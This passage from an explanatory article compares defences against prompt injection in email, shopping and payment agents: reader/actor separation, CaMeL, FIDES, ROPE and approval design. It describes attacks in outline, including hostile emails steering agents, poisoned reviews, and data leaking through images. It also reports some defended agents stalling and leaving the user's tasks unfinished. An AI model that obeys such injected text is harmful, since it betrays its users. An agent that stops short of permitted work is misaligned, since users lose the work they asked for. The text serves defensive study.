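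They then tried those 649 emails on three other versions of the assistant. Two versions split the work between a reader agent, which received the email and could only store a summary, and an actor agent, which could send mail but saw only the summary. Some versions required the summary to consist of four fixed fields: sender, subject, body summary and action items.

| Version | Successful attacks | Share of the 649 |
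|---|---|---|
| One agent | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, fixed fields | 92 | 14.18% |
| Separate reader and actor | 2 | 0.31% |
| Separate reader and actor, fixed fields | 0 | 0% |

Separating the agents helped far more than the fixed fields did. With fixed fields alone, one agent still had access to both the hostile email and the sending tool, and 28.3% of the attacks that aimed to steal a budget figure succeeded.

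The top row is 100% because the researchers kept only the emails that had worked. Some of these emails would probably have failed on a second try against the same agent, so the other rows may look slightly better than they should.

Cheng and Tsao overstate their defence when they write that it holds "regardless of how convincing any individual injection payload is". The reader can't send mail, but the actor can, and it reads a free-text summary of the email body. A checking program found injected content in 63.7% of the summaries, and the researchers let all of it through to see what would happen. The actor never acted on it, but the researchers did not test attacks written to survive the summary, and they acknowledge that such attacks could weaken the defence.

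They also did not measure how well the divided assistant does its normal work. It could be considerably less useful, because in real use the checking program would reject or alter any summary that contains an email address, and many genuine requests contain one.

### Numbers instead of sentences

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let their quarantined agent pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list written in advance. Unlike free text, these cannot hold an instruction. They also limit how many values the agent can pass on, so that an attacker cannot spell out a message in numbers.

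They tested this on WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products. The agent, running on GPT-4o, received 500 shopping requests and tried each one five times. WebShop has no reviews, so the researchers generated some and added hostile text to one review of the product that best matched each request. The text was meant to deter the agent from choosing that product and make it buy something else.

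In the protected version, a quarantined agent gave each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The shopping agent received the median of each score and the number of reviews. Suppose five genuine reviews of a kettle get support scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The median is 8, and adding one hostile review with a score of 0 leaves it at 8. A competitor would have to post six such reviews to lower the median to 0.

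| | Unprotected agent | Protected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 31.7% | 0% |
| Requests fully satisfied without an attack | 21.8% | 22.4% |

The attack figure counts only products the agent normally found. The number of satisfied requests differed by three out of 500, so the protection did not noticeably hurt the agent's performance here. But the agent was poor at shopping to begin with, and a better agent might make more use of the reviews.

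The setup in the experiment also protects against only one of the two main attackers. The shopping agent still read the rest of the product page directly, including the description, which a seller writes on a real marketplace. The description would therefore need the same treatment.

In a second test, an agent arranged meetings by email, and a hostile recipient tried to make it reveal the user's calendar. This worked in 63% of email threads with an ordinary agent and in none when the quarantined agent could pass on only a list of time slots. The share of meetings arranged correctly stayed about the same, at 90% and 91%. Performance fell much more for an agent that repairs software, from 68.3% of bugs fixed to 45.0%, because reducing a bug report to numbers and categories discards information in its wording. A support inbox may be more like the repair agent than the scheduling agent if its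 customers describe unusual problems.

### CaMeL and the origin of each value

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) extends the dual LLM design. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short computer program for the whole task. Separate software, called the interpreter, runs the program, calls the tools and has the quarantined model extract any data it needs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter records where every value came from and who may read it, and checks each tool call against rules written in ordinary code before making it.

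Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the report he requested in the meeting notes. The program finds the notes, extracts Bob's address and sends the report. An attacker who tampers with the notes can replace Bob's address with their own, but cannot add a step to the program. The interpreter has a record that the address came from the notes and that the report is not meant for the person at that address. It can then block the email or ask the user to confirm it, as TechSpot describes.

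Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the design after two and a half years of what he considered alarmingly little progress. Later tests mostly support its security but disagree about its usefulness. Many use *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated environment with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases:

- *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarizes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance.
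- In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The rival system that gives the paper its name completed 59.
- *MetaPermit* (2026) reports that CaMeL often read the necessary data and then stopped. In 5,581 cases, both the attack and the user's task failed, and 4,706 of these runs had no more than two tool calls.
- Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, found that CaMeL completed no tasks at all on AgentDyn, a harder set of tests in which agents have to change their plans as they work.

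An assistant that stops after reading the mail is safe from many attacks, but it doesn't finish the user's task. The low completion rates may understate what CaMeL can do, since they come from groups presenting competing systems that had to fit CaMeL into their own test software. They are still a good reason for buyers to ask for completion rates along with attack rates.

CaMeL also takes more computing. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than simple filters, partly because the programs it writes are long.

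A company that divides work among several agents needs a further safeguard. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that one agent can pass outside text to another as if it were a trusted request, even when CaMeL protects both. In its tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL on each agent, and none succeeded when the agents also kept data separate from instructions in their messages to each other. This last version completed fewer tasks, but only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

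### FIDES and its two labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a Microsoft system called FIDES. It gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether an outsider could have influenced it and one for who may read it. Anything the assistant derives from several pieces takes the strictest labels among them. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then the permitted readers of a summary of both are

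{Ann, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the labels against two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted text did not influence that action, and it may send data only to people allowed to read that data. Developers can apply either rule or both, depending on the tool.

These rules address the central failure in EchoLeak, where an outsider's email determined what Copilot did with an employee's private messages. But the data leaked through an image in Copilot's answer, and Costa and colleagues checked only tool calls in their tests. A mailbox assistant would need the same checks on its answers, and their design allows this.

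Under strict labels, everything an ordinary agent does after reading one outsider's email counts as untrusted, so it can barely act. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the planning model and lets a quarantined model answer questions about it, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer contains only one bit, too little to hold an injected instruction, so a developer can let the agent act on it.

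The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without rule checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers examined them and judged that they were not real successes. The next table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

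| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On a simple average of the four rows, an unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. That is a large drop, but the ordinary agent with the same checks did worse, averaging 42%. A stronger model reduced the loss on some tasks. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

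Token use depends heavily on the design. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer through the screen, a version of CaMeL increased token use by a factor of about 1.9, compared with almost 30 for a version of FIDES. The FIDES version sent the full history to the planning model at every step.

### When the outside text contains the order

Many of the banking tasks failed in FIDES because the rules worked as intended. These tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the rules do not allow an agent to make a payment based on an untrusted file.

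Suppose an office manager tells an agent to pay the bill in the latest email. The agent has to take the account number from the bill. If the rules allow this, an attacker can get paid by sending a false bill, but if the rules forbid it, the agent cannot pay genuine bills either. The origin of the account number does not show whether the office owes the money. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) discusses a similar payment task and treats this problem as a limit that such systems share.

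Ma and colleagues reduce this trade-off by choosing the rules separately for each task. Their system, also called ROPE, accepts a sensitive value if it appears in the user's request, in the user's own records, or in a message from a sender whom the user named and the mail system verified. In an order history, ROPE accepts the order number but not the product description, because the seller wrote the description.

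On AgentDyn, which includes shopping tasks, an unprotected agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks, and 49.6% of attacks succeeded. With ROPE, it completed 36.7% of tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. Attacks that adapted to the defence did little better. In the bill example, the office manager could tell the agent to pay a particular supplier's bill, and a stranger's bill would fail the check.

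Like AP2's mandates, ROPE does not guarantee that the agent chooses well among permitted values. Ma and colleagues also exclude misleading answers from their threat model, so ROPE would not stop a false email summary.

### A refund request by email

Suppose a customer writes to a shop that the €39 kettle from order 48213 arrived with a cracked lid and that she wants her money back. The shop could handle the request in four steps:

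1. A reader model with no tools extracts the order number and picks one reason from a list: damaged, wrong item, not delivered, unwanted or other.
2. Ordinary code sends a link to the email address on the order. The customer has to open it and log in.
3. The code checks that she placed the order, that the shop sent it within the last 30 days, that the reason qualifies and that nobody has refunded it already.
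4. If the price is €50 or less and she has had fewer than two refunds this year, the code pays. Otherwise, an employee decides.

Suppose the email also contains hidden instructions to refund €500 to a different card. The model may treat these instructions as genuine, but it has no field for an amount or a card number.

| Item | Where it comes from | What a hostile email can change |
|---|---|---|
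| Order number | The reader model | It can name another order, which the code rejects unless the same customer placed it |
| Reason | The reader model, from the list | It can give a false reason |
| Amount | The order record | Nothing |
| Destination of the money | The card that paid for the order | Nothing |

Employees should see the original email next to the order record when they decide on an exception, because hostile text in the email could falsify a model's summary. The shop should also reply from a template, so that the email cannot influence the reply.

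The customer can still lie. If she writes that an intact lid is cracked, the model extracts the reason correctly, every check passes and the shop pays €39. She could have done the same through a web form with no language model. Jacob and colleagues consider such deception distinct from prompt injection, and their defence does not prevent it either.

Shops can limit the loss with measures they used long before they had chatbots. The rules allow each customer at most two automatic refunds of €50 a year, or €100 in total. A thousand dishonest customers could still take €100,000, so the shop also needs a daily total above which every request goes to an employee. For expensive goods, it can delay the refund until the carrier has scanned the returned parcel.

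The design reduces how much the shop can automate. A customer who complains about two orders in one email, or whose problem fits no reason on the list, has to wait for a person.

### Simpler controls

Many businesses will not rebuild their assistant around two models, but they can get part of the protection from cheaper measures.

A list of permitted recipients, enforced by ordinary code, would have kept Zenity's attacker from receiving any replies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against treating all internal mail as safe, because an injected message could ask an employee to approve something or ignore a security alert. A list also doesn't work for an agent that has to answer new customers, but the code can allow replies only to the address on the customer's order and restrict which records the agent can open.

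Blocking remote images in an assistant's answers prevents the method that EchoLeak and SearchLeak used to steal data, and most users would hardly miss the images. Exempting some sites from the block weakens it, as those two attacks and ForcedLeak showed. A vendor can avoid this problem by allowing no outside images, although data can still leak if a user clicks a malicious link.

Setting prices in ordinary code would have prevented the $0 trip in Tenable's test. A shop that wants its chatbot to negotiate can put a minimum price in the code.

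Permissions are harder to get right because assistants are useful partly for what they can access. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving an agent no more access than its user has, and less where possible. Their example booking assistant looks up free time slots but cannot read the descriptions of calendar events. In Miggo's attack on Gemini, the hostile text was in such a description, so this restriction would have kept it from the model. The restriction would also have prevented the assistant from telling the user what a meeting was about.

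### Whether people read what they approve

Almost every design above leaves some decisions to a person. The main objection is that people who have to approve many actions stop reading the requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Costa and colleagues call this "confirmation fatigue". An attacker can also write a request that looks harmless to the person approving it.

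The concern is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite studies on topics such as mental fatigue and app privacy notices, but none on people supervising email agents. They also note that even a careful user can miss private data hidden in characters the screen does not show. Checking a message takes more effort on a phone or smart speaker, where the assistant reads it aloud.

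Approval requests can be few and specific. Suppose an agent sends 200 emails a day and asks for approval each time. At ten seconds each, the user would spend over half an hour a day clicking "yes", and would soon do it without looking. If ordinary code automatically allows replies that have no attachments and go to known contacts, perhaps five emails a day would still need approval. For each one, the screen can show what is unusual, such as that the agent wants to send a customer list to an address the office has never written to.

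Code has to determine and display that fact, because if the model writes the explanation, the injected text that caused the action can also supply a convincing excuse for it. AP2 applies the same principle by requiring purchases to be approved on a screen that doesn't use a language model.

Asking for approval only rarely also has a weakness, because the code determines which actions count as routine. A reply to a known contact might contain a false invoice amount, and nobody would see it before it went out. A business therefore has to choose which actions need approval by how much harm a mistake could do, and keep the requests few enough that someone reads them. Approving each payment to a new account or release of customer records is a small burden, but if every routine reply needs approval, people will probably stop reading the requests after the first week.

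### What a shop or office can set itself

Willison points out that end users can't protect themselves with the design patterns or CaMeL, because only the people who build an application can adopt them. A small shop that rents a chatbot cannot split the chatbot's model in two or make it track where each value came from.

Customers do control the systems around the assistant, such as the order software, the mail server and the accounts they connect to it. The options vary between products, but the work generally divides as follows:

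| Control | What the shop or office can do | What the vendor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Connect only the records, folders and tools that the job needs | Offer narrow tools, such as one that changes a travel date but not the price |
| Prices and refunds | Set prices and limits in its own order system | Make sure the assistant's tools cannot override them |
| Recipients | Restrict where the agent's account can send mail, if the mail server allows it | Check each recipient in code before sending |
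| Customer reviews | Exclude them from the chatbot's knowledge, if the plugin allows it | Separate them from the shop's own text and mark them as untrusted |
| Images and links in answers | Usually nothing | Block them or restrict where they can lead |
| Confirmation | Switch it on where the product offers it, and decide who approves what | Have code, not the model, show the recipient, the amount and the data |
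| Separate reader and actor, tracking of origins | Nothing, unless it builds its own assistant | Build them into the product |
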